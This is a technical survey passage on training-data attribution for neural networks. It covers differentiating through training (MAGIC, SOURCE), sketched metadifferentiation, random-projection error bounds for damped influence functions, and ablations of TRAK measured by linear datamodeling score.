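For a model with 86 million parameters, nearly 45% of the scores were not finite after the backward pass through all 30,518 steps. The vector $u_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$, above the single-precision maximum of about $10^{38}$. Limiting the size of $u_t$ made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 12 subsets each.

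This growth can be a real property of training rather than a numerical error. If a tiny change early in training leads to a very different model, the exact derivative is huge and is accurate only for changes far smaller than removing an example. Higher numerical precision would then give finite scores that still fail to predict the results of retraining.

The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints, trained a little further and attributed only those steps. With 512 sequences per batch, the smaller model's LDS was between 0.90 and 0.99. It fell to $-0.08$ when they extended the window to 400 steps and to 0.08 when they cut the batch to 64 sequences. They kept the amount of data fixed, so smaller batches meant more steps, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of batch size and step count. In four 100-step windows on a model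 with 152 million parameters, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. A plain dot product of gradients at one checkpoint scored near zero on the same subsets.

Validity therefore depends on the training recipe, and a high LDS for one recipe does not guarantee a high LDS for another. Scores that are valid for one run also do not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and the correlations between the resulting rankings were between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Even at 0.09, if the runs differed only by seed, one run's scores would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the average over all seeds, and the average of ten runs would have a correlation of about 0.7 with it.

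Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the corpus overall, and this enrichment recurred across runs. Because it appears at both ends of the ranking, the enrichment measures sensitivity rather than benefit. In a separate experiment that measured benefit directly, the model solved none of 200 test problems after the worked examples were deleted, compared with 148 after random deletion.

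### Costs, and sharing a pass between queries

SOURCE's computation grows with the number of checkpoints. With six, as in most of the experiments, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this factor from the number of checkpoints to the number of segments, but loses some accuracy. The user also needs the checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule, which the model's developer may not have released.

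MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training for every query. One CIFAR-10 image takes 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation those methods need hardly rises with more queries. A hundred queries with MAGIC would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, which is enough to measure the effects of many removals directly by retraining.

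Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of backward passes by combining queries, whereas random projection compresses the gradients. Differentiation is linear, so a pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. With fewer passes than queries, they estimate each query's scores by projecting them onto the combined scores already computed. This projection requires dot products between the combined scores and each query's unknown scores, which one forward pass through training supplies for all queries at once.

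The best combination depends on the goal. Suppose that three queries have scores $(10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ for two training examples, and there is time for one backward pass. Measuring the first query recovers 98% of the total squared size of the scores but predicts nothing about the other two queries. Measuring the second gives the exact scores for both the second and third. Chen and colleagues therefore propose MAGE, which favors queries with large gradients and aims to reconstruct the scores, and SPELL, which weights queries equally and aims for a high average LDS. They report that each method outperformed the available alternatives on its own objective, for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and for a 92-million-parameter language model.

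Both methods approximate the scores that MAGIC would give, and SPELL's derivation assumes that those scores predict retraining almost perfectly. Sketching therefore reduces the compute needed for attribution where the full derivative is valid, but it can't make attribution accurate for a run like the 30,518-step one, where the derivative itself fails to predict the effects of removals.

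## What random projection does to an inverted matrix

Most attribution methods for large models compute scores at a single checkpoint instead of differentiating through training. The size of the gradients is a major difficulty for these methods. Each gradient of a billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, so the gradients of a million training examples take up 4 petabytes. Random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which has one column per parameter but only $m$ rows. With $m=4{,}096$, the million compressed gradients take up 16 gigabytes, and the curvature matrix shrinks to 4,096 by 4,096 entries, small enough to invert directly. *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings* (2026) lists random projection among the three approximations that make the attribution method TRAK efficient.

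### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

The entries of $P$ are typically random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/m$. The average of $P^\top P$ over random draws is then the identity matrix, so the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma describes how far a single draw can be from this average. For any fixed set of $n$ vectors, a random projection with

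$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

rows preserves the distance between every pair to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, with high probability. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. For 50,000 gradients and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,080, which leaves out a constant factor.

Distances also determine dot products, because $4g^\top q=\lVert g+q\rVert^2-\lVert g-q\rVert^2$. Applying the lemma to the gradients and their negatives therefore shows that projection changes the dot product of $g$ and $q$ by at most a small multiple of $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert\lVert q\rVert$. This justifies random projection for methods that score examples by plain dot products of gradients.

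### Why the lemma does not cover influence scores

An influence score also contains an inverse. Let $F$ be a curvature matrix with no negative eigenvalues, such as the Gauss-Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher, and let $g$ and $q$ be the training and query gradients. Without the factor $1/n$, the exact damped score and its projected version are

$$\tau_\lambda(g,q)=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}q,\qquad \tilde\tau_\lambda(g,q)=(Pg)^\top\big(PFP^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}(Pq).$$

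Attribution methods compress first and then invert the compressed matrix. The lemma would bound the error if we instead computed $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}q$ first and then compressed the result along with the training gradients, but this requires the inverse product at full size, which projection is meant to avoid. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that the attribution literature often cites the lemma to justify compressing before inverting, although preserving distances between gradients does not control the inverse.

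As an extreme case, suppose 5,000 training gradients all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, $F$ is their empirical Fisher, and there is no damping. Each example then has a score of 5,000 for itself and 0 for every other example. Randomly projecting the gradients to 1,000 dimensions changes a typical distance between them by only about 2%, but the average self-score falls to 1,000 and the scores between different examples go from 0 to a typical size of 28.

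The fall to 1,000 does not depend on which projection we draw, as long as the compressed gradients span all 1,000 dimensions. Dividing the self-scores by $n$ gives leverages, which sum to the number of dimensions the gradients span. Compression reduces this sum from 5,000 to 1,000, however well it preserves distances.

### Without damping, the projection must reach the rank

The range of $F$ consists of all combinations of the directions in which $F$ has nonzero curvature, and the rank $r$ of $F$ is the dimension of that range. For the empirical Fisher, the range is the span of the training gradients. Hu and colleagues prove that projection preserves every undamped score between gradients in the range if and only if $P$ is injective there, meaning that it sends no nonzero vector in the range to zero.

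If $P$ is injective, it only changes the coordinates in which we describe the range, and undamped influence scores do not depend on coordinates. This is easiest to see when $F$ and $P$ are both square and invertible:

$$(Pg)^\top(PFP^\top)^{-1}(Pq)=g^\top P^\top P^{-\top}F^{-1}P^{-1}Pq=g^\top F^{-1}q.$$

The scores are exact even if $P$ badly distorts lengths and distances. The distance preservation that the lemma guarantees is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving undamped influence scores.

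If $P$ is not injective on the range, it maps some nonzero gradient in the range to zero. That gradient's projected self-score is then zero, while its exact self-score is positive, so the relative error is 100%. No smaller bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients in the range.

A projection to $m$ dimensions can be injective on the span of the training gradients only if $m$ is at least $r$, the dimension of that span. A Gaussian projection of that size is injective there with probability one. When a model has far more parameters than training examples, the gradients are usually linearly independent, so $r$ is about $n$, the number of examples. For a million examples, the compressed curvature matrix would need about $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes. A smaller projection may preserve some individual scores, but it cannot preserve all of them.

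### With damping, the effective dimension matters

Damping reduces the required size, because an error in a direction's curvature hardly matters when the curvature is far below $\lambda$. The size then depends on the effective dimension, the sum of the damping filter $s/(s+\lambda)$ over all directions, which roughly counts those with curvature above $\lambda$:

$$d_\lambda(F)=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

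where $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $F$.

Suppose the eigenvalues are $1/j^2$ for $j$ from 1 to 5,000. The rank is 5,000, but the effective dimension can be much smaller:

| Damping λ | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 155 |
| 0.000001 | 1,373 |
| 0.00000001 | 4,636 |
| 0 | 5,000 |

At first, dividing the damping by 100 makes the effective dimension about ten times larger. It then levels off as it approaches the rank.

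Hu and colleagues prove that if $m$ is at least a constant times $(d_\lambda(F)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\tilde\tau_\lambda(g,q)-\tau_\lambda(g,q)\big|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\tau_0(g,g)}\sqrt{\tau_0(q,q)}$$

for all $g$ and $q$ in the range at once. The right-hand side uses the undamped self-influences $\tau_0$, even though the scores on the left are damped.

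The proof has four main steps:

1. Write $g=F^{1/2}y$ and $q=F^{1/2}y'$, and let $\tilde F=F^{1/2}P^\top PF^{1/2}$. The exact score is then $y^\top F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}y'$, and the projected score is the same expression with $\tilde F$ in place of $F$.
2. The squared length of $y$ is $\tau_0(g,g)$, and likewise for $y'$. It is therefore enough to show that $F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $\tilde F(\tilde F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every direction.
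3. This holds if $\tilde F+\lambda I$ is within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon/2$ of $F+\lambda I$ in every direction. Inverting the two matrices then gives a difference of at most $\varepsilon/\lambda$. The difference in step 2 is $\lambda$ times as large, so it is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. To satisfy step 3, $P$ has to preserve lengths only after we multiply each direction by $\sqrt{s/(s+\lambda)}$. The squares of these weights add up to $d_\lambda(F)$, and a standard bound on estimating covariance matrices from random samples gives the required number of rows.

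The saving in rows comes from step 3. The usual approach would require $\tilde F$ itself to be within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ of $F$, so $P$ would have to preserve even the flattest directions accurately, which would take on the order of $r/\varepsilon^2$ rows.

The undamped theorem also no longer guarantees an exact score once damping is added. A projection that rescales $F$ also rescales both gradients, and without damping these changes cancel. But the projection does not rescale $\lambda$, so a damped score can be wrong even when $m$ exceeds the rank.

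### A matching lower bound

In the worst case, the number of rows in the projection must also grow in proportion to the effective dimension. Hu and colleagues construct a curvature matrix with $k$ eigenvalues equal to $\lambda$ and other nonzero eigenvalues that are much smaller, so its effective dimension is about $k/2$. The factor $s/(s+\lambda)$ is most sensitive to a relative change in the curvature $s$ when $s=\lambda$. With probability at least $3/80$, a Gaussian projection with $m$ rows changes the squared length of some direction among these $k$ by a relative amount of at least $\frac12\sqrt{k/m}$. A gradient along that direction then has a large error. If $m$ is below $k/\varepsilon^2$, the error for some gradient is at least $\varepsilon/32$ of its undamped self-influence, with probability at least $1/32$.

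The lower bound rules out a better general guarantee for Gaussian projections that covers all gradients at once. But in the proof, the gradient is chosen after the projection is drawn. A gradient fixed in advance will usually have a smaller error, so the bound is little help in estimating the error in a typical score.

### What the error bound can hide

The division by undamped self-influence matters a great deal in directions of low curvature. Take $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, damping of 0.1 and a projection with the single row $(1,1)$. The effective dimension is $0.909+0.091=1$, the same as the number of rows. The projected curvature is $1+0.01=1.01$, and both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a compressed gradient of 1. Every projected score between them is therefore $1/1.11=0.90$:

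| Training and query gradients | Exact damped score | Projected score | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.008 |
| (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 9.09 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The score in the second row falls by 90% because the projected matrix adds the curvatures of the two directions, which gives the gently curved direction a curvature of 1.01 instead of 0.01. But the theorem's normalized error divides the error of 8.19 by the undamped self-influence of $(0,1)$, which is 100, so it is only $8.19/100=0.08$. For this projection, the largest normalized error over all pairs of gradients is 0.14, which makes the approximation look much better than it is for $(0,1)$.

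For a gradient along a direction of curvature $s$, the undamped self-influence is $1/s$ times its squared length and the damped one is $1/(s+\lambda)$ times it. A normalized error of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows a relative error in the damped self-score of

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\right).$$

When the curvature is a tenth of the damping, the bound on the relative error is $11\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing a relative error of 10% at that curvature requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.009, and the projection then needs 121 times as many rows as it does for $\varepsilon=0.1$. If $s/(s+\lambda)$ is below $\varepsilon$, even a projected score of zero satisfies the bound.

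Hu and colleagues conclude that with damping, low-curvature directions can be "safely discarded" without degrading the approximation of the damped score. This is correct for their normalized error, but a query that depends mainly on those directions can still lose most of its damped score if they are discarded. This may matter for queries about rare content.

### Projection as extra damping

The two-direction example is one case of a more general effect. When there are too few rows, the compressed gradients of gently curved directions overlap with those of sharply curved ones and take on some of their curvature. For Gaussian projections with many rows, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives the average result. The projected score is close to an unprojected score with a larger damping $\lambda'$, which satisfies

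$$\lambda'\left(1-\frac{d_{\lambda'}(F)}{m}\right)=\lambda.$$

In the example with 5,000 perpendicular gradients, every curvature is $1/5{,}000=0.0002$ and $\lambda$ is zero. With 1,000 rows, the equation gives $\lambda'=0.0008$, so the average self-score is $1/(0.0002+0.0008)=1{,}000$, as before.

For the eigenvalues $1/j^2$ and a chosen damping of 0.0001, the equivalent damping is:

| Rows m | m ÷ effective dimension | Equivalent damping |
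|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.00042 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.00014 |
| 1,550 | 10 | 0.00011 |

With 100 rows, the damping is in effect four times as strong as intended. With ten rows per effective dimension, it is about 10% stronger. Individual scores also vary around this average from one projection to another.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more projection rows did not always give better attributions, and the best number of rows depended on the damping. The extra damping from projection may help explain both findings. If the chosen $\lambda$ is too small for the scores to predict retraining well, a smaller projection can improve them by increasing the effective damping.

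### Kronecker-structured projections

Storing $P$ is a problem for large layers. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs considered earlier, a dense projection to 4,096 numbers has 270 billion entries, or 1.1 terabytes. A Kronecker-structured projection $P=P_A\otimes P_E$ uses one small matrix for the activations and one for the output gradients. If each has 64 rows, the result again has $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers, but the two matrices together have only 1.3 million entries. The compressed version of a gradient matrix $V$ is $P_EVP_A^\top$, which the software computes without forming $P$. LoGra, an attribution method for language models, compresses gradients this way.

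This structure suits K-FAC, which approximates a layer's curvature as $F=A\otimes E$, where $A$ comes from the activations and $E$ from the output gradients. The projected curvature is then also a Kronecker product, $(P_AAP_A^\top)\otimes(P_EEP_E^\top)$.

Hu and colleagues show that, without damping, projection preserves influence scores exactly only if $P_A$ is injective on the range of $A$ and $P_E$ on the range of $E$. $P_A$ therefore needs at least $\operatorname{rank}(A)$ rows, and $P_E$ at least $\operatorname{rank}(E)$. K-FAC averages $A$ and $E$ over many examples or tokens, so both may have full rank even when there are far fewer training examples than weights. If they do, exact preservation allows no compression.

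With damping, it is enough for the numbers of rows to be of order

$$m_A\sim\frac{d_{\lambda/\lVert E\rVert}(A)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad m_E\sim\frac{d_{\lambda/\lVert A\rVert}(E)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\lVert A\rVert$ and $\lVert E\rVert$ are the largest eigenvalues, and the damping is no larger than their product. The total size $m_Am_E$ therefore grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Halving the error takes 16 times as many numbers per gradient, compared with 4 times for an unstructured projection.

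The earlier proof does not carry over directly, because the rows of $P_A\otimes P_E$ are not independent. Hu and colleagues split the error of the combined projection into three parts. With $\Delta_A=P_A^\top P_A-I$ and $\Delta_E=P_E^\top P_E-I$,

$$P^\top P-I=\Delta_A\otimes I+I\otimes\Delta_E+\Delta_A\otimes\Delta_E.$$

Hu and colleagues bound each part using the theory for ordinary projections. The first part would remain even if $P_E$ were perfect, so $P_A$ has to be accurate to within about $\varepsilon$ by itself, and the same applies to $P_E$. This is why they say that the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ does not come from a loose proof, although their formal lower bound covers only unstructured projections.

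The product of the two effective dimensions can also be larger than the effective dimension of $F$. If $A$ and $E$ both have eigenvalues $1/j^2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, each has an effective dimension of about 15. The product is 231, while $A\otimes E$ has an effective dimension of about 55. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the unstructured guarantee requires 5,500 numbers per gradient and the structured one requires 2.3 million. These sizes are sufficient in the worst case, so a much smaller structured projection may work well in practice.

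The theory for structured projections does not cover EK-FAC. EK-FAC's refitted eigenvalues are no longer products of eigenvalues of $A$ and $E$, so neither the curvature matrix nor its projection is a Kronecker product. Hu and colleagues call extending the theory to EK-FAC an open problem. However, their theorem for unstructured projections holds for any positive semidefinite matrix, including EK-FAC's.

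### Leakage from queries outside the range

All of these guarantees assume that the query gradient lies in the range of $F$. Training gradients do when $F$ is the empirical Fisher, but the gradient of a query about new data usually has a component $q_\perp$ outside their span. This component contributes nothing to any training example's exact score. Projection can mix it with the training gradients and create a spurious score, which Hu and colleagues call leakage.

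Suppose $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, the training gradient is $(1,0)$ and the query gradient is $(0,1)$. The exact score is zero with or without damping. With the projection row $(1,1)$ and damping of 0.1, the projected score is $1/1.1\approx0.91$, as large as the training example's score for itself. This projection is injective on the range of $F$, so it preserves all undamped scores between training examples, but it can still change the scores of queries whose gradients lie outside that range.

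Hu and colleagues prove that for $k$ queries, a projection with on the order of $(r+\log(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ rows limits the leakage in damped scores to

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert q_\perp\rVert\left(\frac1\lambda+\frac{2\lVert F\rVert}{\lambda^2}\right).$$

Without damping, the factor in brackets becomes one over the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The proof requires $P$ to nearly preserve lengths within the range and to keep the compressed $q_\perp$ nearly perpendicular to the compressed range. Adding queries changes the bound little, because it depends only logarithmically on their number.

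But the required size depends on the full rank even with damping, so a low effective dimension doesn't reduce it for the queries that users usually care about. The bound is also very loose. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a largest eigenvalue of 1, the factor in brackets is 20,100, so guaranteeing leakage below 1 for gradients of length 1 would require more than $10^8$ rows for every dimension of the range.

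Leakage is probably much smaller than this in practice. With a Gaussian projection, the compressed $q_\perp$ is independent of everything in the range. For a fixed training gradient, the leakage therefore averages zero over random projections, with a standard deviation of at most

$$\frac{\lVert Pg\rVert\,\lVert q_\perp\rVert}{\lambda\sqrt m}.$$

This limit contains neither the rank nor $1/\lambda^2$. For gradients of length 1, $\lambda=0.01$ and 1,500 rows, it is about 2.6. The rank enters when the bound must hold for every possible gradient in the range, but a user with a fixed training set does not need a bound that general.

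### Measured error and predictions of retraining

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on logistic regression and a fully connected network, both trained on MNIST, and on a ResNet-9 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. Each setting had 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples. They used the empirical Fisher, whose rank is therefore at most 5,000, and repeated each measurement with five random projections. The projections were sparse (mostly zeros), which makes them faster to apply.

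The plots in Hu's dissertation, *Advancing Generative AI via the Science of Data* (2026), show that the eigenvalues fell quickly in all three settings, by roughly eight orders of magnitude for logistic regression, six for ResNet-9 and four for the fully connected network. At moderate damping, the effective dimension was far below the rank.

Hu and colleagues then measured the normalized error from their theorem and plotted its 95th percentile against $m/d_\lambda$. Once the number of rows was about as large as the effective dimension, the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{m/d_\lambda}$, as predicted. This suggests that the constant in the theorem is modest and that leakage shrinks quickly as rows are added, even though the bound is loose.

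The small size of these errors is less informative. For the fully connected network, the 95th-percentile error ranged from about $10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-8}$. If the training gradients are linearly independent, each has an undamped self-influence of 5,000 under the empirical Fisher. A normalized error of $10^{-4}$ between two training examples then corresponds to an error of 0.5 in the unnormalized score, which could be larger than the exact damped score.

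Stronger damping reduces the normalized error almost automatically, because it shrinks the scores but not the undamped self-influences. In the two-direction example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 reduces the normalized error for $(0,1)$ from 0.08 to 0.00009 and the relative error from 90% to 9%. But the larger $\lambda$ also removes most of the curvature information. The exact score of $(0,1)$ is ten times that of $(1,0)$ when $\lambda=0.1$, but only 1.1 times when $\lambda=10$.

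The damping with the smallest projection error is therefore not necessarily the best for predicting the results of retraining. Hu and colleagues tested this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and found that an intermediate damping was typically best. The highest scores were roughly 0.6 for logistic regression, 0.25 for the fully connected network and 0.2 for ResNet-9. Since the sweep included projections with far more rows than the rank, most of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 probably comes from noise in the retrained models or from the influence estimate itself.

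They recommend choosing the two settings in sequence:

1. Use a large projection and a small validation set to find the damping $\lambda^*$ with the highest LDS, or the best result on whatever measure the user cares about.
2. Keep $\lambda^*$ fixed and choose a number of rows of at least $C\,d_{\lambda^*}(F)$. In their experiments, a $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough to come close to the best LDS.

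This order avoids choosing strong damping merely because it makes the projection look accurate. But the first step needs a large projection and, if the measure is the LDS, a set of retrained models. Users of random projection often lack the resources for these. Results from three small settings also do not show whether the same range of $C$ applies to language models.

The rule also saves much less when the best damping is small. With the eigenvalues $1/j^2$, it requires 150 to 1,500 rows at $\lambda=0.01$ and 1,550 to 15,500 at $\lambda=0.0001$. The upper end of the second range is about three times the rank. With only 5,000 training examples and the empirical Fisher, it would be simpler to compute the damped scores exactly from the 5,000-by-5,000 matrix of dot products between the full gradients. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a tension with Wang and colleagues' evidence that low-curvature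 directions help predict retraining, and they leave open how projection and damping together affect such predictions.

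## Projected gradients in working attribution methods

The theorems on random projection cover a single model, curvature matrix and damping value. Attribution methods in use take further shortcuts, whose errors can offset or add to the projection error. TRAK is the best documented of these methods because researchers have tested its steps one at a time by retraining and analysed them in theory.

### TRAK in five steps

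TRAK treats a trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. For a classifier that gives the correct class a probability $p$, it uses the log-odds $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the output. The cross-entropy loss then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression, however many classes there are. Park and colleagues compute the scores as follows:

1. Linearize the output around the trained parameters, so that each training example is described by the gradient $g_i$ of its log-odds.
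2. Multiply every gradient by the same Gaussian random matrix with $k$ rows, which gives a short vector $\phi_i$.
3. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and score example $i$ for a query with compressed gradient $\phi$ as $\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data.
5. Shrink every score towards zero by a constant, and set scores smaller than the constant to zero. Cross-validation picks the constant with the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on the trained models.

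Step 3 leaves out the division by one minus the leverage and each example's weight in the curvature matrix, $p_i(1-p_i)$, both of which appear in the usual formula for logistic regression. TRAK gives every example a weight of 1, so its matrix is neither the Gauss-Newton matrix nor the empirical Fisher, which uses the weight $(1-p_i)^2$.

Suppose a direction matters only to a group of examples, and the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct label of each. Dropping the weights multiplies their scores by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. Without the weights, TRAK therefore assigns much less influence to examples in directions where the model is already confident.

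Park and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on a ResNet-9 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 2,000 projection rows:

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK without thresholding | 0.499 |
| With the leverage correction | 0.499 |
| With the weights p(1 − p) | 0.403 |
| With both | 0.430 |
| Without the factor 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix accounts for most of the accuracy, so it matters how projection distorts it. But restoring the theoretically correct weights made the predictions worse, probably because these weights give almost no curvature to directions in which the model is confident. Without damping, the formula then predicts large movements in those directions that a training run of limited length would never make.

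The averaging in step 4 also helps without a principled justification. It averages the factor $1-p_i$ over models separately from the rest of the score, then multiplies the two averages. If two models have $1-p_i$ equal to 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest of the score equal to 4 and 1, this gives $0.5\times2.5=1.25$, while the average of the products is 0.65. Using more models does not remove this difference, which is the covariance between the two factors. But averaging the products instead lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.416.

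TRAK needs this averaging over models to do well. In the two-class setting, its LDS was 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 with 100. On all ten classes, TRAK reached 0.271 with 20 models, while an influence function computed from one model reached 0.037. Part of that improvement came from averaging, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of TRAK's projection and linearization.

The models do not need to be fully trained. With 100 models on CIFAR-10, gradients taken after 5 epochs gave an LDS of 0.204, and gradients taken after 25 epochs gave 0.308. The models also do not all have to come from separate runs. Twenty checkpoints from each of five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 independent models. Much of the variation that averaging removes therefore comes from sources other than the random seed.

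### Why more projection rows can lower the LDS

Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose and then fell as the projection dimension $k$ increased, even though a larger projection preserves dot products more accurately. The peak came at a larger $k$ when they averaged over more models. They suggest that a small projection regularizes the scores, and that the best $k$ balances this benefit against the approximation error.

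TRAK's formula contains no damping, and with $\lambda=0$ the equivalent-damping formula in the previous section reduces to $d_{\lambda'}(F)=k$. Projecting to $k$ rows therefore acts like whatever damping would make the effective dimension equal to $k$. For the eigenvalues $1/j^2$ used in that section, 15 rows act like damping of 0.01, 155 rows like 0.0001 and 1,373 rows like 0.000001, so varying TRAK's projection size also varies its effective damping over several orders of magnitude.

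Random error gets worse too as $k$ approaches the number of training examples. Return to the 5,000 perpendicular training gradients of length 1. A query identical to one of them should score 5,000 for that example, and a query perpendicular to all of them should score zero for every example. For Gaussian projections without damping, the average score of the matching example is $k$, and the typical size of a spurious score is $\sqrt{kn/(n-k-1)}$, where $n=5{,}000$:

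| Rows k | Score of the matching example | Typical spurious score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 24 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 35 | 28 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 71 | 35 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 141 | 28 |
| 4,900 | 4,900 | 497 | 10 |

As $k$ increases, the matching score keeps approaching its exact value, but once $k$ passes half the number of examples, $n/2$, the spurious scores grow faster. Near $k=n$ the compressed matrix is almost singular, and its inverse magnifies small accidental overlaps. If $k$ exceeds $n$, the matrix has no inverse.

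Averaging over models with independent projections reduces the spurious scores but not the extra damping. A larger $k$ therefore works better with more models, because it reduces the damping and averaging offsets the noise it adds to each model's scores. This is consistent with the peak moving to larger $k$ as models are added.

Another ablation fits the same explanation. When Park and colleagues averaged the models' matrices of dot products between training examples before inverting, instead of averaging the finished scores, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.120. They infer that a network resembles a collection of linear models more than a single one. But averaging these matrices is equivalent to joining the models' compressed gradients end to end, so five models with 2,000 dimensions each already supply 10,000, as many as there are training images in the two classes. The undamped inverse then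 has no regularization left, which could explain much of the drop.

The best projection size depends on the damping and the number of models, so the best size found in one setting doesn't predict the best size in another.

### How far each of TRAK's steps departs from exact retraining

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the errors from linearization, the Newton step and projection, relative to exact leave-one-out refitting. It analyses the version of TRAK that keeps the curvature weights and the leverage correction.

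The theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, $d<n$, and labels drawn from the model itself with some true parameter vector $\beta^*$. The loss must be strongly convex in the output. The curvature matrices must be well conditioned, meaning that their largest and smallest eigenvalues have the same order of magnitude. With $b$ for the length of $\beta^*$, and leaving out logarithmic and similarly slow factors, the orders are:

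| Quantity | Query identical to the example | Query independent of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from linearization | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from the Newton step | $b^2/n^{3/2}$ | $b/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after projection | $(b^2/n)\,(k/d)$ | $(b/n)\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The error from the Newton step becomes negligible relative to the effect as $n$ grows, but the error from linearization can be as large as the effect, however much data there is. Part of the linearization error only rescales the scores. With three equally likely classes, treating the log-odds as linear in the parameters gives half the true curvature, which doubles the scores. In a simulation with three classes, the 95th percentile of the linearized scores was 1.8 times the true value for both identical and independent queries.

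Projection shrinks the scores of identical pairs by a factor of $k/d$ but those of independent pairs only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. The ratio between the two therefore falls from order $b$ to order $b\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions would halve this ratio.

Whether we can rely on that ratio depends on which bounds are two-sided, and most are not. For projected scores, Tong and colleagues prove a lower bound for identical pairs and an upper bound for independent ones. Together these guarantee that the ratio is at least of order $b\sqrt{k/d}$. They do not prove that it falls that far, so the recommendation to make $k$ much larger than $d/b^2$ is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. The evidence that the orders are sharp comes from simulation. The next table compares the largest scores in each group (95th percentile over 95th percentile) in the three-class simulation, which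 had 200 parameters:

| Projection size | Measured ratio | Unprojected ratio × √(k/d) | 5th percentile of identical ÷ 95th of independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.98 | 8.98 | 1.49 |
| 0.75 d | 7.89 | 7.78 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 d | 6.57 | 6.35 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 d | 5.11 | 4.49 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 d | 3.91 | 2.84 | 0.42 |

The square-root rule matches the decline closely until half the dimensions remain, then somewhat overstates it. The last column shows whether even weak identical pairs outscore strong independent ones, a stricter requirement that fails at a quarter of the dimensions. The recommended condition does not predict this failure, because the theory leaves out constants that determine whether the requirement holds. In this simulation $b^2=100$, so $d/b^2$ is 2, and even the smallest projection has 20 rows, ten times that value.

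Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK loses the exact ranking of training examples but still separates strong influences from weak ones. They also tested rankings on CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier of 1,800 parameters on 200 features. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 sampled training images by how much removing each one would raise the log-odds of the correct class, and compared the top of the ranking with the one found by refitting. The table gives the average overlap:

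| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization only | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Projection to 1,350 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Projection to 900 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Projection to 450 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random guessing | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With 450 rows, TRAK identifies the top 50 barely better than chance, but its single top choice is right far more often than a random guess. This supports the claim about strong influences, although TRAK is still not very reliable, since it misses the most harmful example three times out of four.

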